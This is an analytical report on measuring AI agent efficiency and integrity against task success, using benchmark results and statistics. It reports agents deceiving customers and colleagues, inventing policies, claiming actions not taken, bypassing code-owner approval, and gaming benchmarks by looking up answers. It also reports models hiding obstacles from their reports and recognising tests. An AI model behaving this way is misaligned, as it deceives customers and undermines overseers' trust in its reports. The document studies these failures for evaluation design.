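Cost per attempt can depend on success even though its formula doesn't include the success rate. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which compares complete agents on six benchmarks, reports that failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. In the invented example below, two agents spend the same amount whenever they have the same outcome.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
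|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Cost of a successful run | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of a failed run | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.10 | $1.30 |
| Cost per success | $1.38 | $3.25 |

The bias can also go the other way. *CarryOn* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in memory, warns that an agent's total cost can be low because it failed early.

Harder tasks may explain part of the extra token use in failed runs. *GIM* (2026) found that token use rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty for essentially every model.

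A fairer test matches tasks, as Liu and colleagues did for tasks that two models both solved, and adds a separate comparison on tasks that both failed. Thirty models may have few such tasks in common, so the retailer could instead fit a regression:

log(cost) = task effect + outcome effect + model effect + noise.

The model effect is then the efficiency score. A model effect 0.22 below average on the natural-log scale means the model spends about 20% less than average on the same task with the same outcome. The retailer should calculate efficiency and success on different halves of its tasks, as with success and compliance.

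This regression assumes that failure raises every model's cost by the same proportion. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares eight models on SWE-bench Verified and reports that they generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The retailer should therefore also estimate model effects separately for successes and failures, since a model that uses few tokens when it succeeds may use many when it gets stuck.

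Differences in token use on identical problems are good evidence that some models habitually use more tokens than others. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* measures waste more directly. This 2026 paper ran every intermediate program that an agent wrote, found the first one that passed all the tests, and counted the tokens the agent used afterwards. The smaller models, Gemma and Qwen, used hundreds or thousands more tokens after reaching a working solution. Some of that work may have been sensible checking, because agents didn't always run the tests. When the count began only after the agent had seen the tests pass, Qwen used fewer than a hundred further tokens, but Gemma still used hundreds to thousands.

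### Money, time, tokens and steps

Before correlating efficiency with success, the retailer has to check that its efficiency metrics agree, because they may not. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the same scaffold. Their accuracy was similar, at 64.6% and 66.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol used 74% fewer tokens, 50% fewer actions and 39% less time per task, but it cost more, at $0.200 per task compared with $0.169 for Grok. These figures imply that GPT's average price per token was about 4.6 times as high as Grok's.

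A model's price can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. They also identified the models with the best accuracy for a given number of tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars.

Caching is another reason why measuring efficiency in dollars can give different results from measuring it in tokens. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so two agents with the same token count can have different costs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, tokens and dollars had different relationships with accuracy, mainly because of prices and caching. One of the scaffolds in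 the study did not cache at all.

Cutting tokens may increase cost. In an experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

Steps and tokens are related by arithmetic, but not proportionally. An agent usually rereads the history of its run at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the total input over n steps is

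k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2.

Doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps therefore raises input from 55k to 210k tokens, almost fourfold. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro. When the average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls, input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a factor of about 3.5, compared with the 3.6 predicted by the formula.

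Time is harder to compare because it depends on hardware and network traffic. Kapoor and colleagues did not report times because they ran many tasks in parallel, and delays from providers' rate limits would not have reflected normal use. However, when Sun and colleagues valued a user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, waiting made up over 80% of the estimated total cost of GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. That share would be much smaller for a user who does other work while the agent runs.

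The best efficiency metric depends on the claim. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says token counts are not comparable across models and providers, and recommends dollars per attempt and per verified success, with the prices stated. Those measures suit a buyer, but for a claim about behaviour, the retailer could apply one fixed set of prices for input, cached and output tokens to every model. This removes the effect of price changes, but it treats a token from a small model as equal to one from a large model, which takes more computing power to produce.

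The retailer has chosen tokens and tool calls as its two measures of efficiency. They will probably correlate strongly, partly because models reread more text in longer runs. That correlation would be evidence that some models tend to work more briefly than others, but it would not show that those models are cheap or fast.

### Evidence from leaderboards that report cost

The case for reporting cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Models give varying answers, so calling one several times can raise its success rate. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, simple baselines that used such methods outperformed complex agents and cost much less. With only an accuracy ranking, readers would have credited some agents' designs for gains that extra calls could have produced.

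Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also show that more reasoning does not reliably improve task success. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed result is that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. If effort made no difference, accuracy would fall by chance in about half the combinations and tie in a few, so 21 is close to the expected number. The result is better evidence that extra effort often brought no gain than that it did harm.

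Across models, token use and accuracy correlated positively on six of the nine benchmarks. If efficiency means using fewer tokens, it correlated negatively with success on those six, whereas cost per success has a positive correlation between efficiency and success built in. This is weak evidence of a general trade-off, since six or more of the nine correlations would be positive about 25% of the time if each sign were a coin toss.

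Agents with similar success rates can have very different costs. Princeton University's *HAL* website lists two agents that scored 9.2% on SciCode, one costing $1.74 for the whole benchmark and the other $111.11. On tau-bench's airline tasks, two agents scored 56%, one costing $11.36 and the other $42.11. Each pair differs in both model and scaffold, so we can't attribute either cost gap to just one of these. The website has stopped adding new models, and these examples date from 2025.

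*The Open Agent Leaderboard* allows a cleaner comparison because four of its top five rows use the same model. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
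| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |

Changing only the scaffold raised both success and cost. The most successful Opus agent completes 11 more tasks per 100 than the cheapest one and costs $476 more, or about $43 per extra success, which is far more than either agent's average cost per success. The two ReAct agents have the same success rate, but the one with Opus costs almost six times as much. That gap may reflect prices more than behaviour because it is measured in dollars.

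More recent models show similar gaps. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 for $136 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354. Opus therefore cost about $44 more for each additional task completed, although a gap of five tasks could be due to chance. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort each completed 97.4% of 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. Efficiency can therefore still distinguish agents when success no longer does. But a benchmark on which nearly all agents score close to 100% cannot show whether efficiency and success are related.

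How much a cost difference matters depends on the value of a completed task. Huang scored four agents on τ²-Bench by

utility = success rate − λ × cost in dollars,

where λ is the amount of success that one dollar is worth. With λ at zero, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. Once λ reached 0.0514, or about five percentage points of success per dollar, o4-mini overtook it. Put the other way round, a buyer should prefer o4-mini if a completed task is worth less than 1 / 0.0514, or about $19.50.

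That threshold is uncertain because none of the six pairwise differences in success among the four agents was clear under Huang's criteria. If the two models were equally successful, the cheaper one would be the better choice at any positive λ. The switch also does not show that efficiency and success are separate traits, because the most successful agent could cost more than the second most successful even if the two traits were strongly correlated across all agents.

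### Trait or budget setting

If users can change how much an agent spends by adjusting its effort setting, efficiency may reflect the chosen budget more than a trait of the agent. Sun and colleagues tested this with eight models, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed on each benchmark. For a matched comparison, they compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so higher effort was not needed to solve them. From low to extra-high effort, the average cost on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0-fold for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose 4.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

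The reasoning-effort setting does not fully control spending. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls on its matched tasks, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

The rule for choosing effort also changes efficiency. Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest effort level and retrying at the highest only if an external check found a failure. Compared with always using the highest level, this raised Kimi K3's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt. In Huang's analysis, counting a τ²-Bench task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by about 18 to 20 points.

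Figures from Arena, which scores models on users' own agent tasks, show one current model at three budgets in October 2026.

| GPT-6 Luna's effort | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −4.80% | $0.01 |
| Medium | −1.04% | $0.02 |
| Max | +2.86% | $0.08 |

Net improvement combines task completion with signals such as tool reliability, so it does not measure success alone. Cost varies eightfold across Luna's settings. Across models at maximum effort, it ranges from $0.08 for Luna to $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5, a factor of 77. This suggests that settings do not explain all the variation in cost, but the larger range also reflects differences in price and in the tasks that users gave each model. Arena's list also leaves out any model that another beats on both score and cost, so score and cost necessarily rise together in the list.

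One way to accommodate both views is to run each model at several budgets and compare the resulting curves. A budget setting moves a model along its curve, while the curve itself belongs to the model and its scaffold. A simple curve has two parameters:

success rate = ceiling × cost / (cost + h),

where the ceiling is the success rate the model approaches with unlimited spending, and h is the cost at which it reaches half of that. Suppose model M has a ceiling of 90% and an h of $0.40, and model N has a ceiling of 72% and an h of $0.10.

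| Cost per attempt | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 30% | 48% |
| $1.10 | 66% | 66% |
| $5.00 | 83% | 71% |

N does better on small budgets and M on large ones, so neither is more efficient at every budget. If M were run at $5.00 and N at $0.20 for a leaderboard, M would look successful and N efficient, but much of that contrast would come from the difference in budgets. Calling one model more efficient would be easier to justify if it did better at every budget.

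The ceiling and h also allow a test without a built-in correlation, since a model can have any combination of the two. Success and efficiency would look like one trait if models with higher ceilings consistently had a lower h, and like separate traits if the ceiling and h were unrelated. The retailer would need more than three budgets to estimate both parameters well, and it would have to allow for correlated errors in the two estimates, because they come from the same curve. It would also need another formula for any model whose success falls as spending rises.

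A curve can mislead if extra effort raises the success rate through something other than skill. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could reveal the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

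The evidence favours treating efficiency as separate from success, but not as a single trait. Agents with the same success rate can differ several-fold in cost, and some models use far more tokens than others on the same problems. But an agent's spending also depends heavily on its settings and its provider's prices. The retailer's plan gives all thirty models the same budget limits, but they can still spend different amounts within those limits. If the retailer tests each model at only one effort level, its conclusion about efficiency will apply only to those settings.

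## Testing whether integrity is separate from task success

Like efficiency, integrity can overlap with task success, but the overlap comes from the tasks rather than the scoring formula. For example, an airline agent that cancels a ticket against policy breaks a rule and usually also fails the task.

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues tried to measure integrity directly with a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They found that agents often break rules while completing tasks successfully, but their results don't show that integrity and success are unrelated.

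### How Procedure-Aware Evaluation works

The method scores agents on utility, efficiency, procedural integrity and interaction quality, which is how well the agent served the customer. Its efficiency scores cover turns, time, tokens and tool calls, plus a judge's verdict on whether the agent made redundant calls.

To define integrity, Cao and colleagues divide the agent's actions at step t, Aₜ, into reading data (Rₜ), changing data (Wₜ) and sending messages (Cₜ). They compare these actions with the policy, P, and with everything the tools have returned up to that step, S≤ₜ. An episode scores 1 on a check if the condition in the table holds at every step, and 0 otherwise.

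| Check | Condition at every step | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance, I₁ | Aₜ satisfies P | Changing a flight's destination when only the date may change |
| Policy faithfulness, I₂ | Policy claims in Cₜ ⊆ P | Inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency, I₃ | Action claims in Cₜ ↔ (Rₜ, Wₜ) | Agreeing to transfer the customer, then not doing it |
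| Data faithfulness, I₄ | Data in Cₜ ⊆ S≤ₜ | Quoting a total of $282 when the tools imply $542 |

An agent can pass policy compliance and fail policy faithfulness in the same conversation, for example by correctly refusing a refund but justifying the refusal with a rule that doesn't exist.

The gated success score also includes two interaction checks, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes (I₅) and answered direct questions (I₆):

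U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆.

U is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. The other terms are also 0 or 1, so a single false price reduces a completed task's score to 0. Cao and colleagues concede that this treats all violations as equally serious. They left out three other checks, on tone, identity and personal data, because all the models passed them every time.

### How many successes were corrupt

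GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each retail and airline task in tau-bench four times. GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge and was given the policy, information about the correct outcome and the whole transcript. In the table, the corrupt share is the share of completed tasks that failed at least one of the six checks. The last two columns count a task only if the agent succeeded in all four trials.

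| Domain and model | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share | Success in all four | Gated success in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
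| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. Gating reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi on the retail tasks but not on the airline tasks, where Kimi led with and without gating.

One of GPT-5's corrupt successes shows that an agent can mislead people without failing the task. A customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but described the customer as a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The colleague might then have granted benefits the customer wasn't entitled to. The benchmark still counted the task as a success because it required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

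Some apparent violations came from flaws in the benchmark. In another episode, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered to book a new flight. The simulated customer agreed, but the same message contained the signal to end the conversation, so the agent could not book the flight. The judge marked the missing booking as a broken promise, yet the benchmark would have failed the agent for changing the database if it had made the booking. The episode still counts as a corrupt success because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer, who had explicitly refused.

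Cao and colleagues checked the judge in several ways. For two kinds of error, they used a program to compare the agent's actions with the expected ones. The program found an unexpected action in 60 of the 67 episodes where the judge had reported an unnecessary call, and in 155 of the 171 where it had reported a forbidden action. This only partly confirms the judge's reports, because an unexpected action isn't always forbidden. The researchers also read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 124. Counting only those, the corrupt shares are about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 74% for Mistral.

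These checks mostly start from errors the judge reported, so they reveal little about errors it missed. Im found that several judges passed nearly every forbidden change, so the true corrupt shares could be higher. The comparison would also be unfair if GPT-5 were more lenient towards its own conversations than towards the others.

The percentages also describe models from 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, and Kimi K3 has succeeded Kimi-K2-Thinking. The method still applies to newer models, but their corrupt shares may differ.

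### Why three agents can't show that the traits are unrelated

Cao and colleagues go further and call integrity orthogonal to (uncorrelated with) the other three axes, because Mistral was reasonably efficient and answered customers' questions yet had the lowest integrity. One such agent is enough to show that good scores on the other axes don't guarantee integrity, but not that the correlation is zero.

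Testing three agents can't show whether integrity is separate from task success. Once they are ranked by task success, there are six ways to rank them by integrity. If no scores are tied, one of these gives a Spearman correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. The correlation can't be 0, and two unrelated traits would produce 0.5 or more half the time.

The next table gives the rank correlations between policy compliance and other measures in Cao and colleagues' results, with higher scores always better.

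| Measure | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 1 |
| Judge's verdict on efficiency | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speed | −1 | −1 |
| Respecting the customer's wishes | 1 | 1 |
| Answering direct questions | 0 | −0.5 |

The single 0 occurs only because GPT-5 and Mistral tie at 0.98 for answering questions. The other figures are also sensitive to small differences. Kimi and Mistral differ by 0.1 seconds in average retail time, and if they swapped places, the correlation with speed would go from −1 to −0.5.

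Success and compliance are positively correlated in both domains, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.55 in retail and 0.88 in the airline tasks. This is evidence against orthogonality, if it is evidence of anything. With only three agents, the usual formula for a confidence interval can't be applied, because it divides by the square root of the number of agents minus three, which is zero.

A high share of corrupt successes doesn't by itself show that integrity is separate from task success. Suppose 40% of every agent's successes are corrupt. Gated success, which excludes corrupt successes, would then be 0.6 times ordinary success for every agent, and the two scores would correlate perfectly. A company would have good reason to worry about the violations, but both scores would rank the agents in the same order.

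### When breaking a rule also changes the success score

The positive correlations are hard to interpret because tau-bench's database check already enforces part of the policy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) states that an agent gets no reward if it violates any rule. The 131 airline episodes that Cao and colleagues read contradict this, since all received full reward.

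An agent's tools partly determine whether a violation reaches the database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a cancellation tool that checks whether a reservation exists but not whether the policy allows cancellation. A forbidden call goes through without an error, which the paper calls a silent policy violation. A stricter tool would reject the call and leave the record unchanged, and the agent could still recover. The same agent could therefore score higher on both success and integrity just because its tools were stricter.

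An experiment on τ²-Bench's airline tasks shows how much integrity and task success can overlap. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a program that sat between the agent and its tools and refused any change that broke a rule on a compiled list. It refused 33 calls across 24 of 100 episodes, including 14 ineligible cancellations and eight wrong compensation amounts. The success rate rose by 15 points (interval 4 to 26), and the share of tasks completed in both attempts rose from 26% to 44%. The program would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's own solutions.

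The underlying model was the same with and without the program, so its ability had not changed. Success on these tasks therefore depends partly on rule-following. If the furniture retailer used similar tasks to score utility, it would find some correlation between utility and integrity even if rule-following were unrelated to other skills.

Cao and colleagues' airline results are consistent with such an overlap. The table gives the approximate share of each model's successful and failed episodes that contained each fault, calculated from their scores and the number of faults they found in corrupt successes.

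| Fault | GPT-5, successes and failures | Kimi, successes and failures | Mistral, successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 11% and 24% | 15% and 31% | 28% and 88% |
| Misstated the policy | 9% and 16% | 23% and 15% | 31% and 65% |
| Claims and actions differed | 6% and 9% | 1% and 7% | 17% and 24% |
| Gave false data | 2% and 0% | 8% and 10% | 33% and 70% |

All three models broke the policy at least twice as often when they failed as when they succeeded. False statements were less consistent. Kimi misstated the policy more often when it succeeded, and gave false data about equally often either way. We would expect this if the database check catches wrong actions but not wrong words. But Mistral's false statements were about twice as common in failures. Difficult tasks might cause both problems, or the judge might have been harsher on failures because it had information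 about the correct outcome.

Other benchmarks make integrity conflict with task success. In the main tasks of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), an agent that keeps the rule always falls short of the goal. In one task, Gemma 4 26B had to merge a code change that needed a designated code owner's approval. It used an emergency option to make a reviewer who had already approved the change an interim code owner. *Unfinished-Bench* also describes ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicts with the agent's rules.

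Agents also take shortcuts on benchmarks that weren't designed to tempt them. When Kapoor and colleagues inspected logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol often read the correct fix in the project's history. These shortcuts raise success and would lower integrity if the rules prohibited them.

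The invented example below shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Skill is an agent's chance of doing the work correctly, and rule-following is its chance of obeying a rule. The two are unrelated across the four agents and independent within each episode.

| Agent | Skill | Rule-following | Success if violations cause failure | Success if the rule is irrelevant | Success if the goal requires a violation |
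|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| U | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| V | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

For the same agents, the correlation between success and rule-following is 0.70 on tasks where violations cause failure, 0 where the rule is irrelevant, and −0.93 where the goal requires a violation. A mixture of these tasks could produce almost any correlation in between, so an analyst should calculate the correlation separately for each type of task.

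### A design that could separate the traits

For its main test, the retailer should use tasks in which keeping the rule neither helps nor prevents success. For example, a customer might ask to change a delivery date and also ask how long the warranty lasts. The database shows whether the agent changed the date, and a human annotator who doesn't know the result can check the agent's answer about the warranty. The retailer should still score success and integrity on separate halves of the tasks.

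Every agent also needs enough opportunities to break a rule. In *PROBE* (2026), which trains models to find policy violations by other agents, an auditor playing a customer repeatedly tried to book flights for eight passengers. The agent never called the booking tool, so the check on the passenger limit could not detect anything. The agent often searched for flights but rarely booked, cancelled or changed them. Its caution prevented some violations but also hid whether it would have kept the rules had it acted.

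Suppose agent X changes a record in 20 of 100 episodes and breaks a rule in two of those 20, while agent Y changes a record in 80 and breaks a rule in four of those 80. X breaks a rule in a smaller share of all episodes than Y (2% against 4%), but in a larger share of the episodes where it changes a record (10% against 5%). The retailer can make opportunities to break a rule more equal by writing requests in pairs, such as a return on day 29 and another on day 31 under a 30-day policy. An agent that refuses everything would handle every forbidden return correctly but fail every permitted one.

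The number of agents limits how precisely the correlation between integrity and task success can be estimated. If thirty independent models showed a correlation of exactly 0, the 95% interval would still run from about −0.36 to 0.36. Narrowing it to ±0.30 would take about 43 models, and ±0.10 about 385. The retailer is therefore unlikely to prove that the two traits are uncorrelated.

It is easier to show that success and integrity are related but separate. An observed correlation of 0.50 across thirty models has an interval of about 0.17 to 0.73, which rules out a near-perfect correlation between the measured scores. But if both measures have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for noise widens the interval to about 0.21 to 0.91. The retailer's rule requires the whole interval to be below 0.80, so the retailer would have to call this result undecided. More precise scores or more models could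 settle it.

Some larger studies use part of this design. Desai and colleagues compared capability and safety but did not test agents. Podivilov and colleagues tested agents, but one judge scored both the end result and compliance with instructions. Neither study shows how closely integrity and success are related in customer-service agents.

### Whether integrity is one trait

An agent can obey every rule and still lie about its work, or break a rule and report it truthfully. The three models in Cao and colleagues' study rank in almost the same order on all four integrity checks, which suggests that the checks measure something in common. But the models differ in the faults they are most prone to.

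These profiles can mislead because they are shares of each model's own faults, and GPT-5 had far fewer faults in total. A mismatch between claims and actions accounts for 19% of the faults in GPT-5's corrupt airline successes, compared with 15% for Mistral and 2% for Kimi, so Cao and colleagues say that GPT-5 leads in this kind of failure. But the mismatch occurred in seven of GPT-5's roughly 120 successes and in 14 of Mistral's 81, which makes it almost three times as common in Mistral's. Without the four Mistral cases that the simulator caused, Mistral's rate would still be about twice GPT-5's.

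The mixture of faults still seems to differ between models (chi-square test on the 178 faults, p ≈ 0.007). This p-value overstates the evidence because it treats the faults as independent, when one conversation can contain several and the same 50 tasks were run four times. If the differences are real, they are compatible with a general tendency towards integrity plus specific weaknesses, as in a bifactor model, but three agents are too few to estimate either part.

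Results for two recent models give some evidence that conduct and honest reporting can change separately. According to highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those based on agent work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. An average over all the tests could hide this difference. The comparison covers only closely related models from one company, so it doesn't show how conduct and honest reporting correlate across agents in general.

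The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a particular problem for integrity scores because an agent that recognises a test may follow rules it would break in normal use. Its integrity score would then be too high even if its success score were accurate. If some models recognise tests more often than others, the integrity ranking will partly reflect how well each model recognises tests.

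The retailer treats integrity as formative, so its total is meaningful either way, but it should report each kind of violation separately as well. If an update cut forbidden refunds from 5% of episodes to 2% and raised false reports of completed work from 2% to 5%, with no episode containing both, the total would stay at 7%. The retailer would lose less money on refunds, but more customers would wait for deliveries that nobody had arranged.

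## Working out why rankings change from one metric to another

Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi ranked higher once Cao and colleagues excluded corrupt successes. A reversal like this has five possible causes: sampling error, the mix of tasks, the scoring method, the scaffold or test protocol, and a real difference between the traits the two metrics measure. The reversal alone is therefore not enough to show that the metrics measure different traits.

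An analyst should check the five causes in that order, partly because each check usually takes more work than the last. The analyst can estimate sampling error and try other task mixes with existing results. Checking the scoring method requires rescoring saved runs, and checking the scaffold or protocol usually requires new runs. Separate traits come last because any of the other four causes can produce the same ranking changes. Several causes can also act together, so finding one doesn't rule out the rest.

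### Sampling error

Suppose agent A would complete 62% of all tasks of some kind and agent B 60%, and each attempts its own random sample of 500. The gap between their measured rates has a standard deviation of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. That is more than the true gap of 2 points, so B will appear to be the better agent about 26% of the time.

Suppose the analyst has a second measure of the same trait, equally noisy and with independent errors. The two measures give different orders whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%. Noise alone produces these differences, so they are not evidence of a second trait.

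| Tasks per agent | One measure gives the wrong order | Two measures disagree about the order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 47% |
| 500 | 26% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4% |

Leaderboards usually give every agent the same tasks, which reduces noise because a hard task counts against everyone, but it may not reduce noise enough to separate agents with similar scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified task by task. Neighbours in the ranking typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, and only those tasks can separate them. For a lead to be significant at the usual 5% level, one agent would have to solve at least 39 of the 61, which would put it 17 tasks ahead. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On the much larger full SWE-bench,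 where scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

Even where two neighbouring agents get different results on a task, the reason may be luck more than different strengths. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on SWE-bench Verified for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. For the model Devstral-2 in one scaffold, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, or 5.5 tasks. A task with a success chance of p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks completed, and two runs differ on it with a probability of 2p(1 − p). Two runs of this agent would therefore differ on about twice the variance, 2 × 5.5², or 60 tasks. Two neighbouring agents in the top thirty differ on nearly the same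 number. Those agents may be steadier than Devstral-2, which completed only 63.5% of the tasks.

With a more typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an analyst needs nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Repeated runs average out the random variation between runs on those 500 tasks, but they don't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

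Sampling error mostly swaps agents with similar scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ranked eight agents in three separate rounds. The same agents came first, second and last each time, and the only swaps were between third and fourth place and among fifth to seventh. If two agents with a large gap on one metric change places on another, sampling error is a poor explanation unless the second metric is much noisier.

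To establish a reversal, the analyst has to show that both leads are real. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 6 points on completion and trails by 1 point on compliance, and each difference has a margin of error of 4 points. A's advantage over B may well differ between the two metrics, but the agents could be equally compliant, or A could be slightly better on compliance too.

### The mix of tasks

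In the invented example below, neither agent changes, but the order depends on how many of the tasks are refunds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on refunds | 80% | 60% |
| Success on exchanges | 40% | 55% |
| Score with 70% refunds | 68% | 58.5% |
| Score with 30% refunds | 52% | 56.5% |

A leads when refunds make up more than about 43% of the tasks. If a leaderboard measured completion on the first mix and compliance on the second, A could lose its lead for reasons unrelated to integrity. The furniture retailer, which scores success and compliance on different halves of its tasks, should therefore put the same share of each task type in both halves. Task mix cannot explain why Mistral and Kimi changed places, because they attempted the same tasks and both metrics covered all of those tasks.

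If the differences between refunds and exchanges are larger than chance would produce, they suggest that the two types of task require partly different skills. That would be a reason to split utility into smaller traits, but it wouldn't show that utility and integrity are separate.

### A procedure for comparing two agents

Huang proposes a procedure for deciding whether one agent's lead over another justifies calling it better. The analyst first states the target mix of tasks, who or what decides success, and the smallest gap worth acting on, which Huang sets at 2 points. The analyst then gives each pair of agents the first label that applies.

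| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no results for a type of task in the target mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert labels and an automatic scorer favour different agents |
| Underpowered | The interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is below 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The target mix reverses the original order, or clearly moves the gap by more than 2 points |
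| Stable | None of the above |

Huang's order puts the scorer ahead of sampling error, but the procedure also records every other problem it finds. Sampling error still comes before task mix, because random variation can look like a task-mix effect. In 300 simulated comparisons where one agent was truly better on every type of task, a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty wrongly labeled 47 as task-mix effects. The full procedure gave the correct label in 99.7%.

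Huang applied the procedure to the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, using a target that gives equal weight to each of the 12 software projects the tasks come from. Of the 45 pairs, 5 were stable, 1 depended on the task mix and 39 were underpowered. These labels are based on a separate 95% interval for each pair's gap. If all ten agents were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Huang therefore calculated simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all 45 gaps at once with 95% confidence, and none of them excluded zero.

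Part of this uncertainty comes from weighting projects equally, which gives a lot of influence to those with few tasks and makes the scores noisier. One leading agent's reweighted score has an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as the interval for a plain success rate on 500 tasks. Plain success rates separate more pairs of agents, provided the agents are further apart. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty differed significantly, and 41 still did after correction for the number of tests.

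A comparison labeled "underpowered" isn't evidence that two agents are equal. Adding tasks may not change the label, because it covers true gaps below 2 points as well as gaps whose size is uncertain.

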